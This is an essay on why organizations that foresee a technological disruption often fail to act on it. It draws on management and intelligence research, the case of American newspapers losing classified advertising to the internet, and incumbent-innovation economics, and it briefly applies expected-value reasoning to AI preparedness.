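# Why organizations that foresee a disruption still fail to act, and what follows for AI preparedness

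## Seeing a change coming and acting on it

Organizations often suffer from a change that someone, frequently one of their own employees, predicted. Researchers in management, intelligence studies and public policy have studied why for decades, mostly through case histories of firms that lost their markets and governments that met a disaster unprepared. In this literature, an incumbent is an organization already established in a market or role when a new technology arrives. Disruption broadly means any technological change that threatens an incumbent's main activity. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who coined the term "disruptive innovation", used it more narrowly for a simpler, cheaper and at first inferior product that wins low-end or new customers while the incumbent keeps improving its own product for its best customers.

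Scott Anthony, who teaches strategy at Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, argues that market leaders see disruption coming but tend to respond badly, contrary to the usual explanation that they notice the change too late. In his book *Epic Disruptions*, Anthony (2025) writes that he has "never once met a market leader that didn't see the disruption coming", and that in many cases the incumbent had helped to develop the technology that later hurt it. In *What it takes to create epic disruption with Scott Anthony*, a conversation with the podcast host Kawasaki, he said the safest bet on a large established company facing disruption is that it will get it wrong.

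Anthony's claim needs some discounting. According to AACSB's *Dealing With Disruption* (2025), he spent more than 20 years at Innosight, the consultancy that Christensen founded. Companies that hire Innosight have presumably noticed something already, so he was less likely to meet leaders who had noticed nothing. "Seeing" a change can also mean noticing a new technology without foreseeing its effects. One of Anthony's examples is the Catholic Church, an early customer for Gutenberg's printing press. The future Pope Pius II admired the legible script of a Gutenberg Bible in 1454. Between 1518 and 1525, a third of the books printed by German presses were Martin Luther's. Anthony grants in a later *Fortune* essay, *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth* (2025), that the Church did not foresee this.

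### Five steps from forecast to response

Five things have to go right between a forecast and a useful response:

1. Someone in the organization knows that the change is coming.
2. The people who decide believe it.
3. Money, staff and attention move toward the change.
4. Routines change, so that people use those resources in a new way.
5. All this happens while it can still make a difference.

In *Harvard Business Review*, Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman proposed a shorter version, which West summarizes in *Best In Brief* as recognition, prioritization and mobilization. They called the typical failure a predictable surprise. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* defines this as a problem that at least some people know about, that is getting worse and is likely to end in a crisis, but that decision-makers still give too low a priority or respond to too slowly. The longer list separates resources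 from routines because an organization can spend heavily on a new technology and go on working exactly as before.

People can also know about a warning without believing it. Henry Kissinger is said to have complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me", a line that Proctor (2025) repeats in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, his review of a book on intelligence warnings. The whole sequence can fail even if no single step is especially weak. If each of the five steps independently succeeds four times in five, all five succeed only about one time in three.

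The proposed barriers act at different points in this sequence. An incumbent that fears cannibalization, the loss of existing sales to its own new product, has a reason to hold back what a newcomer would sell at once. Resource rigidity is a failure to move money, staff and attention toward the change, while routine rigidity is a failure to change how people use those resources once they have moved. In a capability trap, pressure for output crowds out investment in capability, so performance falls and the pressure grows. Incentives can work against action when one party pays for it and others get most of the benefit. Anthony points to threatened power inside the organization and to loss aversion, the tendency to prefer avoiding a loss to making an equal gain.

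### Four outcomes that look alike afterward

It is hard to tell from outside whether a bankrupt firm's managers missed the change, saw it and did nothing, responded badly, or did everything sensible in a business that nobody could have saved. The best evidence for distinguishing these cases comes from *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, in which Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested Christensen's theory on its own examples. They questioned at least one expert on each of 77 cases from two of Christensen's books, and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of the conversation.

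Some managers did fail to see a disruption coming. One expert said that managers in relationship-management software overlooked the threat from Salesforce, which is a counterexample to Anthony's "never once". The meatpackers Swift and Armour are harder to classify because they knew about boxed beef but discounted it, since the meat was frozen and their own attempts at frozen beef had failed.

Christensen's theory centers on incumbents that see a disruption coming and do not act. In 47 of the 77 cases, the experts accepted that incumbents could have responded but failed to. Intelligence scholars similarly distinguish two kinds of failure in the book that Proctor reviews. A Type A failure occurs when an intelligence service does not detect a threat and communicate it, and a Type B failure occurs when policymakers receive the warning and do not act.

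Some firms do act on a change they foresee but act badly, which is hard to identify from results alone. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) describes two drug companies that made similar early bets on biotechnology. Eli Lilly bought Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it for $10 million ten years later. Roche paid $2.1 billion for a controlling stake in Genentech in 1990, and Genentech went on to supply its three best-selling drugs of the 2010s. Lilly's managers may have chosen worse or had worse luck. Firms can also move too soon, and Birkinshaw's examples are General Motors' EV1 electric car and Time Warner's merger with AOL.

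In 30 of the 77 cases (39%), the experts in the MIT Sloan Management Review study doubted that the incumbents could respond at all. American law schools could not move freely into online teaching because the American Bar Association limits how many hours of online courses an accredited school may offer. Postal services had little control over their labor practices or prices, and lacked the skills to beat AOL at email. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, told a journalist that he didn't think Christ could have saved Bethlehem Steel from its pension and health-care costs.

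For a firm in that position, a planned retreat may be the best response. One of the experts, who directs a research program on corporate strategy, said that weaker businesses tend to take what profit they can from a declining market, and that managers on average choose correctly. Counting every shrinking company as a failure to act would therefore misclassify some good decisions.

Only seven of the study's 77 cases (9%) fit all four elements of Christensen's theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), a commentary on an economics blog, observes that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. That matters much more for the 9% than for the 39%, since whether a post office could have beaten AOL does not depend on how one reads Christensen.

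### Hindsight and the selection of failures

One risk of relying on case histories is that a memo that seems prescient may have been right by luck. Suppose the staff of a large company write 300 memos about the future over ten years, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming true by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A historian looking for an ignored warning will almost certainly find one, and will seldom report the other 299 memos.

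In *Predicting history*, Risi et al. (2019) studied nearly two million US diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979. They scored each cable on signs that officials thought it important when they sent it, such as secrecy and urgency markings, then checked which cables State Department historians later put in the official record of American foreign policy. For 1979, the score picked out 770 cables. The historians had chosen 17 of those, and another 151 that the score missed. A machine-learning model that also used the cables' content did better, with 27 correct out of 200, but still missed 141. Importance is not the same as a forecast of danger, but the officials faced much the same problem as executives do, because the messages that would turn out to matter sat among hundreds of others that looked just as urgent.

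Confident warnings can also be wrong. In 1996 a leading observer predicted that the internet would "tear apart banking as we now know it", but, as Birkinshaw points out, the incumbent banks survived. If they had collapsed, the prediction would now be famous as a warning they ignored.

Specialists disagree about how much this hindsight problem explains. The Cipher Brief's *Why correct intelligence often fails* presents the practitioners' view that analysts often identify threats more accurately than later accounts allow, and that the trouble starts when leaders have to absorb a warning and decide. Its examples include the September 11 attacks, Crimea in 2014 and COVID-19. Because all of them are disasters, they cannot show how often equally firm warnings were not followed by one. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, set out to test the common claim that good warnings exist but leaders ignore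 them. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) reports that his team's findings challenge accounts that blame leaders' closed minds and lack of political will.

A fairer judgment has to consider both the analysts who warn and the decision-makers they warn. In *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020) ask whether the analysts were accurate, timely and convincing, and whether the decision-makers paid attention, stayed open to unwelcome claims and accepted sound analysis. They allow for how hard the case was, what resources people had and what else was going on. For instance, Western governments hesitated to accept Georgia's account of Russian intentions in 2008, partly because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms.

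The other mistake is to study only failures. Even if nine in ten failed firms had responded slowly, we couldn't tell whether slowness contributed to failure without knowing how many surviving firms were also slow. Social scientists call this selection on the dependent variable, and studying only successes is the same error. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* finds it in popular accounts of high achievers. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains how risky practices with no effect on performance can look beneficial to someone who sees only survivors.

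Birkinshaw tried to avoid the problem by choosing firms for their position in 1990, not for what happened to them afterward. He followed 58 companies that led six industries that year through to 2020, and most survived. In pharmaceuticals, Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb showed little interest in biotechnology for years, and as late as 2005 drew less than 5% of their drug sales from it. All four later caught up, but if they had failed, it would have been easy to blame their caution. Where a technology changed how customers consumed the product, as streaming did for film, some incumbents made big bets very early, but none gained a lasting benefit.

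In broader counts, too, leading firms rarely collapse. Birkinshaw (2022), in *How Incumbents Survive and Thrive*, found most sectors of the Fortune 500 and Global 500 surprisingly stable over 25 years. London Business School's *The truth about disruption for big business* reports that under 3% of Fortune 500 firms were founded after the Web arrived in 1994. These are the largest companies in the world, with the money to make up for a late start, so the figures may overstate how well incumbents in general survive, but they are still hard to reconcile with Anthony's "safest bet".

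### When inaction is an error

Doing nothing about a forecast is sometimes correct. Preparedness, meaning measures that an organization takes before an event to reduce the harm or speed the response, costs money whether or not the event comes. Early action pays, compared with never acting, if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of the event, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss that early action would avoid, and C the cost of acting. Take a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000 (in millions of dollars, say) and a measure that would avoid 30% of it. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.3 = 30. If the measure costs 20, society should pay for it, even though nine times in ten the event will not happen and the money will look wasted.

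Sensible spending also has a rough ceiling. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on information security is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies their result to AI agents. The expected loss here is 100, so spending 20 is well below the ceiling. A plan that cost 60 and avoided 70% of the loss would still pass the simple test, but on Gordon and Loeb's assumptions a cheaper plan would do better.

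A decision-maker who would bear only a tenth of the loss but pay the whole cost sees a benefit of 3 against a cost of 20, and waits. The calculation is correct, and the decision-maker may fully believe the forecast. More information would change this decision only if it raised the probability above 67%, whereas society should act once it passes about 7%. From outside, the delay looks like a failure to see the disruption coming, followed by a late rush to respond.

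Waiting can also be right for society. Suppose a year's delay would settle whether the event is coming, and action at that point would still avoid 25% of the loss. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × (1,000 × 0.25 − 20) = 23, because nine times in ten nobody spends anything. Acting now is worth only 30 − 20 = 10. But if late action would avoid just 10% of the loss, the value of waiting drops to 8, and acting now is better. The right choice therefore depends heavily on how quickly r falls. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes this kind of "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which early rules may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

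For AI, the same sort of reasoning can produce very large numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs the growth that transformative AI might bring against the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Even with the risk parameters at 1%, the bottom of the range among AI experts, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe. Actual spending on AI safety research is close to zero percent of world output. But the payment in the model buys complete safety, which amounts to setting r at 1. Any safety measure available now would avoid a smaller share of the risk, and if that share is small enough, even this planner should keep most of the money.

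## American newspapers and the internet

For most of the twentieth century, American city newspapers earned most of their money from local advertising. Classifieds, the short paid notices for jobs, homes and cars, were especially profitable because they took few people to produce and many cities had only one big paper left to print them. Michael Shapiro's *The Newspaper That Almost Seized the Future* (2011), a Columbia Journalism Review history of the San Jose Mercury News, describes classified staff who took down advertisements over the telephone more than they sold them. The Mercury News, Silicon Valley's daily, earned $118 million from job advertisements in 2000, about a third of its revenue. In 2003 it earned about $18 million from them, according to *Cautionary tale for old media from 1990* (2007), a blog's excerpt from a *BusinessWeek* article.

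Executives at Knight Ridder, the chain that owned the Mercury News, had expected something like this for years, and so had executives at several rival companies.

### Twenty years of warnings

In 1980 the newspaper publishers' trade association lobbied Congress to stop AT&T, which then ran most of the country's telephone network, from launching an "electronic yellow pages". According to a column in Slate, when a group of publishers met Senator Robert Packwood, he suggested that their real worry was a service that would destroy their advertising base. Katharine Graham, who ran the Washington Post Company and chaired the association, answered, "You're damn right it is." She was right about the danger, but the companies that eventually took the advertisements did not exist yet.

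In 1979 Knight Ridder set up a subsidiary to develop Viewtron, an electronic service that sent pages of text over the telephone line to a terminal attached to a television set, a technology called videotex. Roger Fidler, a newspaper designer who worked on it, recalls in the Shorenstein Center's *Introduction* to an oral history of journalism and digital technology that his boss called it the company's Manhattan Project. Subscribers in Coral Gables, Florida, could read the news, shop, bank and send each other messages. They paid $600 for the terminal, $12 a month and $1 for each hour of use. By 1984 Viewtron had fewer than 3,000 subscribers, and Knight Ridder closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million. James Batten, who led the company, concluded that videotex was "not likely to be a threat" to newspaper advertising or readership in the foreseeable future.

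Robert Ingle, the editor of the Mercury News, disagreed. In January 1990 he wrote a report to Tony Ridder, then head of the chain's newspaper division, describing a world of ubiquitous personal computers and modems, flat screens, portable devices and "communities of interest" whose members did not live near each other. He wrote that newspapers still had the best information on jobs, homes and cars, but that competitors would come. He proposed a cheap laboratory inside the newsroom that would try many services and let readers choose among them. At the time, only 13% of homes in Santa Clara County had a personal computer and a modem. The laboratory, Mercury Center, opened on America Online (AOL) in 1993 and moved to the web in early 1995, ahead of nearly every other newspaper.

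The Washington Post's managing editor, Robert Kaiser, wrote a similar memo in 1992 after a conference in Japan that Apple had helped to organize. He wrote that the Post was "swimming in an electronic sea where we could eventually be devoured" (quoted in Ihle, 2025). He proposed two research projects, an electronic newspaper and an electronic classified product (Anderson, 2012, *Newspapers and digital*). He saw that customers would prefer a quick search to reading columns of tiny type. "Design the electronic classifieds now," he advised (quoted in Adweek, *New Brookings Essay Examines 'The Bad News About the News'*), because he thought the Post could beat electronic competitors only by doing the same thing better than they did.

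By the mid-1990s, Knight Ridder's leaders had heard the warning. When an editor asked Tony Ridder, who became chief executive in 1995, what kept him up at night, he said, "Electronic classified." He recalled in a 2013 oral history interview, the Shorenstein Center's *Tony Ridder*, that the editors seemed to want him to name a worry about journalism instead. The consulting firm McKinsey warned that newspapers would lose 20–30% of their classified revenue by 1998.

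Newspapers had lost none of that revenue by then. Industry-wide classified revenue was still growing in 1998 and peaked in 2000, at about $19.6 billion by the Newspaper Association of America's count. It fell by 71% over the next ten years, CJR reports. McKinsey therefore predicted the loss too early and greatly underestimated its eventual size. The Washington Post still made a profit of $143 million in 2004, twelve years after Kaiser's memo, but lost $164 million in 2009, according to RealClearBooks' *Bad News* (2019).

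These forecasts are harder to dismiss as luck than most. Executives at competing companies repeatedly made the same prediction and named the same line of revenue, and Graham and Ridder had the power to act on it. Other well-placed people disagreed. When the Los Angeles Times' *Stop the Presses* surveyed the industry in late 1993, a vice president of Thomson Newspapers, which owned 112 small papers, saw "no compelling demand" for electronic news. A New York Times Company executive said there was no consumer market for it. He was right about 1993, but his company had recently bought the Boston Globe for $1.1 billion, and it sold the paper for $70 million in 2013.

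### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Timing Technology* that this pattern is common. Forecasters are often right that something is possible and that people will want it, but usually wrong about when. His main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, which described much of what became ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of the people in the book became rich from the ideas. One investor expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was repeatedly disappointed until they suddenly did. Pets.com failed, although Americans later bought enormous quantities of pet food online.

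Branwen argues that a new product depends on several other things being ready at the same time, such as cheap screens, fast connections and enough other users, and nobody can predict when the last of them will arrive. A company that launches before then runs out of money. One that waits for proof loses to somebody else, because a good idea keeps attracting people willing to try it too early, and one of them happens to be trying when conditions become right. He concludes that investors should make many small, varied bets and keep revisiting old failures to see whether they could now work.

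Viewtron fits this account closely. Users liked its electronic mail but had few people to write to. For everything else, a newspaper was cheaper and easier to use. Fidler waited even longer. In 1981 he sketched a newspaper on a portable electronic tablet, which a colleague called a "nutball idea". Knight Ridder gave him a small laboratory in the early 1990s, when he thought suitable flat screens were about five years away. The company closed the laboratory in 1995, 15 years before Apple released the iPad. Ridder points out that Knight Ridder could neither manufacture such a device nor sell it in shops, so knowing when it would arrive would not have helped the company much.

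Being early also made later action harder. A publisher who had believed McKinsey would have seen classifieds booming in 1999 and could reasonably have concluded that consultants exaggerate. Staff at Knight Ridder remembered Viewtron for years and understood that they could experiment only if failure would cost very little. Charlene Li, who joined the company from Harvard Business School in 1993 to develop new products, found that every new idea had to pass an innovation committee and produce revenue within six months. An electronics fair she helped create broke even in its first year, and the company dropped it.

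But timing is a weak explanation for what happened after 1993. Branwen writes mostly about start-ups, which have to bet everything on one date. A newspaper chain with $2 billion in annual revenue could afford to keep a small team experimenting for a decade, roughly what Ingle proposed. He wrote that it would be "nothing short of criminal" if the company that launched Viewtron missed the moment when the market turned. The company did not miss it. Mercury Center was already running when Jeff Taylor started the Monster Board, later the job site Monster.com, in 1994 and when Craig Newmark began posting free listings in San Francisco in 1995.

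Ingle misjudged who the competitor would be. In 1997 he told a newspaper conference that newspapers' monopoly on classifieds would end, and he named Microsoft as the main threat because of Sidewalk, its network of online city guides. Knight Ridder planned a national network, Real Cities, partly to hold Microsoft off, but Microsoft sold Sidewalk in 1999. Knight Ridder had also turned down an early stake in eBay in 1996. Ingle says he wanted to buy control and Ridder refused because he could not see how online auctions fitted with classified advertising. Mary Jean Connors, a senior executive close to Ridder, does not dispute the decision, but says "we looked at a million things" and nobody could tell which one would win. The eBay story is famous because eBay succeeded, and nobody has written a history of the other proposals that Knight Ridder turned down.

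### More money, same newspaper

Newspapers went online quickly. Slate's columnist, drawing on a book by the communication scholar Pablo Boczkowski, reports that more than 750 North American dailies were on the web by April 1998, and all but two of the hundred largest were by July 1999. If the industry failed, it must have failed after deciding to go online.

The most detailed study of that stage is *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, which Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, published in the Academy of Management Journal in 2005. He studied eight newspapers owned by four companies, drawing on 62 interviews, 33 internal documents and 24 events he observed. The distinction between resource rigidity and routine rigidity comes from this paper. Gilbert's main finding was that a sense of threat reduced resource rigidity but made routine rigidity worse.

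At first, the newspapers showed resource rigidity. Managers usually took two years or more to fund proposals for online ventures. One reason was that the customers who paid for the newspaper were not asking for a website. When Gilbert compared the papers' top online advertisers with their top print advertisers, he found only seven matches out of a possible 125. An incumbent also gains less from a new product when some of the income from that product only replaces income the company already has, which economists call the replacement effect.

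The amounts at stake made waiting look sensible. In May 1995 Mercury Center brought in $120,000, including $19,000 from electronic classifieds. At that rate it would make $1.4 million a year, about 0.6% of the newspaper's $250 million revenue. That year the Mercury News's print job listings grew 36%. When Barry Parr, Mercury Center's marketing director, relayed an advertiser's suggestion to make the site free and fund it with advertising, the paper's leaders objected that this would turn a $250 million business into a $25 million one. Parr had no answer because he had only projections to set against their actual revenue.

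As loss aversion would predict, investment in online ventures rose by 200–400% at the newspapers Gilbert studied once managers saw the internet as a threat to the paper. David Easterly, the president of Cox Newspapers, described the same change of mind to the Los Angeles Times in late 1993, a few months after the announcement of a $33 billion merger between a telephone company and a cable company had alarmed the industry. Until then, he said, he could defend not spending money on the new technologies, but now "others will do it if you don't."

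But frightened people also tend to narrow their attention, tighten control and fall back on what they know, and Gilbert saw this happen at the same newspapers. Senior managers took over decisions. The online teams ran fewer experiments and built sites that copied the newspaper. So the extra money went into a very familiar product, and possibly the wrong one.

Accounts from elsewhere in the industry support the last of these findings in particular. The Shorenstein Center's *The Return of Newspapers* says that most publishers saw the web as a way to "repurpose" existing articles, though there were exceptions such as the Boston Globe's Boston.com. Times Mirror, which owned the Los Angeles Times, chose the online service Prodigy over AOL partly because Prodigy gave the newspaper complete control and had room for display advertisements along the bottom of the screen. Ingle told a Los Angeles Times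 reporter that selling advertisements next to news was an old metaphor that would not work in a new medium.

His own company followed the path that Gilbert describes. Mercury Center's early records, which Shapiro obtained from a former manager, showed that users cared little for the day's articles but would pay extra for searchable archives and for NewsHound, a service that collected stories on subjects they chose. Ingle had designed the laboratory to discover this kind of thing. Knight Ridder then put its effort into Real Cities, which was meant to attract national advertisers to a large general audience, much as newspapers always had. People working on its content learned that Ridder himself had to authorize some of the new hires. Meanwhile, the company kept funding its digital operations, which lost $46 million in 2000, $22 million more than the year before.

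This is weaker corroboration than it seems, because the Mercury News was probably one of Gilbert's eight newspapers. He disguised their names, but the plan for the one he called "Beacon A" contains a sentence identical to one in Ingle's 1990 report. Eight newspapers are also a small sample, and papers in the same chain share owners, budgets and bad experiences, so it may be fairer to count them as four companies.

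### Whether to separate the new business

The shared sentence is about whether the new venture should be separate from the newspaper, the point on which Gilbert and Ingle disagree most. Ingle wrote that making the experiment a separate enterprise would be "crippling if not fatal". He wanted reporters, editors and sales staff all to take part. Gilbert concluded that the venture should be separate, because a parent company that feels threatened will keep funding it, while staff and managers with their own offices, some of them from outside the newspaper business, can treat the internet as an opportunity and stop copying the paper.

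Events at the Mercury News support Gilbert's view, at least on how people behave. Ingle was an editor who was quick to fire people, yet he could not get his newsroom to help. When a computer arrived, someone said, "Look, there's Bob Ingle's new train set." Newsroom staff who were asked to post news online replied that they had a newspaper to put out. The unionized sales staff saw the project as a demand on their time or a threat to their way of working, so Mercury Center hired its own salesperson. In December 1996 it moved to separate offices downtown. Bob Ryan, who ran it by then, said the newsroom no longer saw most of its work and did not care about it.

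Moving out did not give the online staff power over the newspapers' advertisers. Each Knight Ridder publisher ran his or her own paper and answered for its profits, and the publishers of the largest papers resisted Real Cities. They also opposed joining the recruitment site CareerBuilder, because it would take job advertisements from their papers. Dan Finnigan, who ran the digital division from 2000, told them that if they did not cannibalize their own businesses, someone else would. Ridder says he agreed, and told the publishers not to worry about "eating our seed corn". He remembers them replying that this was easy for him to say while he was pressing them for results. Ridder in turn answered to shareholders who compared his profits with those of other newspaper companies. Everyone in this chain seems to have understood the forecast. Ingle complained that Ridder would promise to make the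 publishers cooperate and then not do it, as long as they delivered their profits.

The Washington Post is a second example. Its website had offices across the river in Virginia, and Dan Froomkin, who worked there from 1997 to 2003, writes in CJR (2013) that the staff pioneered live discussions with readers and for a while nearly matched the New York Times in online reach. So the routines had changed, at least on the editorial side. But Froomkin says the site had too few journalists, inadequate technical support and overcautious bosses, while the big news at headquarters was the purchase of new color presses. Kaiser and the publisher, Don Graham, had both identified protecting the classifieds as the company's most important financial goal, but neither the site nor the paper managed to do it. A separate unit probably helps with routine rigidity, but it can still lack resources, and it cannot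 make the rest of the company give up revenue.

Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors later tested Gilbert's theory on German booksellers and European mobile telephone companies. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarizes their paper, which partly contradicts Gilbert. He had treated threat and opportunity as opposite ends of one scale, and argued that companies release money only when, and whenever, they perceive a threat. Graf-Vlachy's team found that this scale could not explain what the companies did. They instead asked whether managers expected to lose or gain from the change, and how much control managers thought they had over the outcome.

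Managers who expected a loss committed more money only when they felt a moderate amount of control, probably because people who feel helpless see no point in spending and people who feel fully in control see no need. Contrary to Gilbert's theory, managers who expected a gain could also commit more money if they felt in control. The two studies agree about separate units. Giving a new venture its own identity led its staff to expect a gain and feel in control, and they experimented more.

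The second version explains the newspapers somewhat better. Knight Ridder's publishers were not complacent about the internet in the late 1990s. The company took them on tours of Netscape and other technology firms, and one came home saying the internet would change their future. But when Kathy Yates, who ran the digital division with Ingle, showed them how Microsoft's cheap digital encyclopedia had ruined Encyclopaedia Britannica, they told her that Britannica was in the book business. They accepted that change was coming but did not expect to suffer a similar loss themselves. Both theories rest on case studies, though, in which researchers infer what managers felt from interviews and documents. A manager who has decided to invest may then start to describe the situation as an opportunity, and it is hard to tell from a case study whether the decision or the sense of opportunity came first.

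### What Craigslist took

Craigslist, which grew out of Newmark's listings, opened in different cities at different times, so economists can measure its effect. In *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu compared newspapers before and after Craigslist reached their area, and compared papers that relied heavily on classifieds with papers that did not. They measured reliance by whether a newspaper employed a classified-advertising manager.

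Seamans reports in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* that papers that relied heavily on classified advertising cut their classified rates by 20.7% after Craigslist arrived. The harm then spread to the rest of the business. These papers raised subscription prices by 3.3%, their circulation fell by 4.4%, and their display advertising rates fell by 3.1%. They also became less likely to put their articles online. This seems to conflict with the idea that a threat pushes incumbents into the new medium, although a newspaper could spend more on its website and still hold back articles to protect its print sales.

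Seamans and Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved classified advertisers $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007. Newspapers lost that revenue, but it was just 3% or so of the roughly $157 billion that classifieds would have brought in over those eight years at the 2000 level. The estimate relies on comparing newspapers, so it excludes any damage that all of them suffered equally, and Craigslist did more harm after 2007. Even so, most of the fall in classified revenue must have had other causes, including Monster, car sites such as Autobytel, and two recessions. The Mercury News lost about 85% of its job advertising in the three years after the technology bubble burst, when Silicon Valley employers had stopped hiring.

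In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin used the same city-by-city expansion of Craigslist to study its effects on journalism. They found that papers dependent on classifieds cut newsroom staff after Craigslist arrived, especially editors who covered politics. Political coverage shrank, readership fell, and local voters became more likely to vote for a single party across the ballot. Neither Newmark nor the advertisers who saved money by using Craigslist had any reason to consider these effects.

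### Whether any response could have saved the revenue

Potts, a co-founder of the Post's website, blames timid managers who believed that print would always be profitable. Shapiro, after interviewing many of the people involved, also rejects the idea that the outcome was inevitable. He thinks the Mercury News should have acted on its early data, stopped trying to rebuild a mass-advertising business online, and sold specialized information to people who wanted it.

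That might have supported a decent smaller business, but replacing the revenue from classifieds would have taken an implausible number of customers. The Mercury News lost about $100 million a year in job advertising. It charged $4.95 a month for web access in 1995, so it would have needed about 1.7 million subscribers at that price to make up the loss. Its daily print circulation in the early 1990s was 269,000. Premium services cost more than $4.95, but even at three times the price, the paper would have needed about twice as many online subscribers as its print circulation.

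The other strategy was to win the online classified market, and Knight Ridder came close. Early joint ventures failed because about eight newspaper companies could not agree on how to run them. Then Knight Ridder and the Tribune Company bought CareerBuilder together, kept its managers and later brought in Gannett. Ridder believed that by 2013 CareerBuilder had overtaken Monster as the largest job site. These incumbents foresaw the disruption, bought into the new market and beat the newcomer, but it still was not enough. By Ridder's rough estimate, an advertiser could get the same results from CareerBuilder for about 15% of the price of a print advertisement.

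At that price, moving every one of the Mercury News's job advertisements from 2000 onto a site it owned outright would have brought in $17.7 million, almost exactly what its print job advertisements still earned in 2003, after the collapse. To keep revenue level, the site would have had to sell nearly seven times as many advertisements. In the earlier inequality for early action, r, the share of the loss that action could avoid, was about 0.15 for job advertisements. The publishers also had to share CareerBuilder's income with their partners.

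Starting earlier would probably not have kept classified ad prices high. Newspapers could charge a lot for print classifieds because a competitor would have needed presses and trucks. The Los Angeles Times's downtown printing plant cost $230 million and used 430 tons of newsprint a day. Newmark could compete online from his apartment. A newspaper with a perfect classified site in 1993 would have owned something valuable, but it would eventually have had to match his prices, and most of his listings were free.

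Ridder agrees that the decline was more or less inevitable. He was in charge, so he has an obvious reason to think so, but the figures on classified revenue support him. Managers had more choice about how much of the new market they owned and how soon they stopped planning around the old income. Robert Marbut, the chief executive of Harte-Hanks, had warned in the mid-1970s that new technology would let others encroach on the newspaper's business, and in the 1990s his company got rid of its newspapers, television and radio. Knight Ridder's largest shareholders pushed it into a sale in 2006. None of Ridder's senior managers could give him a reason to expect print to recover, so he recommended accepting McClatchy's offer of $4.5 billion, the only bid. By his account, print advertising across the industry then fell by more than half in six years. Knight Ridder's shareholders had been paid before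 most of that decline, which left McClatchy's shareholders exposed to it.

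## Hard disk drives: measuring the fear of cannibalization

Makers of hard disk drives, which store a computer's data, give economists a better case than newspapers for measuring how much the fear of cannibalization slows an incumbent. The effect is hard to judge in newspapers because recessions and free competitors hit them at about the same time. The disk drive industry went through five sizes of drive in about two decades, and a trade publication tracked the manufacturers year by year. Christensen developed his theory of disruption from the same industry, and he thought cannibalization explained less than people supposed.

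### What an incumbent gains by moving first

Suppose an incumbent makes a profit of 100 from its old product and would make 120 from a new one that replaced it. Innovating is worth only 20 to the incumbent. A newcomer that took over the market with the same product would gain 120, because it has no old profit to lose. If the product costs 50 to develop, only the newcomer should develop it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962. The effect grows with the profit on the old product, so Kodak's high margins on film made it stronger. The problem was even worse for newspapers, since an online job advertisement earned less than the printed one it replaced.

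This calculation assumes that an incumbent that does nothing will keep its 100. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, the economist Richard Gilbert (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it would earn with and without investing in research. What it would earn without investing depends on its rivals.

Gilbert and David Newbery worked out the consequences in 1982. Suppose a rival will certainly launch the new product if the incumbent does not, leaving the incumbent with earnings of 40 and the rival with 60. If the incumbent moves first and keeps the rival out, it earns 120 instead of 40, a gain of 80. The rival gains only 60 by entering, so the incumbent now has the stronger reason to innovate. Economists call this motive pre-emption.

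More generally, let M be the incumbent's profit if it has the new product to itself, and let I and R be the profits of the incumbent and the rival if the rival enters. The incumbent gains more than the rival when

M − I > R, which is the same as M > I + R

In the example, 120 is more than 40 + 60. The condition usually holds because competition pushes prices down, so two firms together earn less than a monopolist would. An incumbent can therefore be worse at research than its rivals and still outspend them, a thesis that *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* attributes to the 1982 article.

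Pre-emption works best when the incumbent knows that the rival is coming. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes Gilbert and Newbery's model as deterministic, so even a tiny lead is enough to keep a rival out. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent's advantage can disappear when nobody knows who will succeed or when. If the rival's project fails, an incumbent that innovated has merely replaced its own product. With a probability q that the rival succeeds, the incumbent's expected gain in the example is

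20 × (1 − q) + 80 × q = 20 + 60q

If development costs 50, the incumbent should invest only when q is above one half. A manager who gives the rival a 40% chance will wait, and one who gives it 60% will invest, even if they agree completely about the technology and both calculate correctly. Knight Ridder's publishers, who expected to lose little, were much like the first manager.

Suppose that a successful rival would take the whole market, earning 120 and leaving the incumbent with nothing. The incumbent's expected gain from investing becomes 20 + 100q, so it should invest once q passes 30%. But unless the rival is certain to succeed, that gain is below the rival's 120. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) similarly credits Reinganum with showing that pre-emption is strongest for "non-drastic" innovations, after which the old product can still compete. The incumbent's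 incentive to invest, relative to the rival's, is therefore weakest when the new technology threatens it most.

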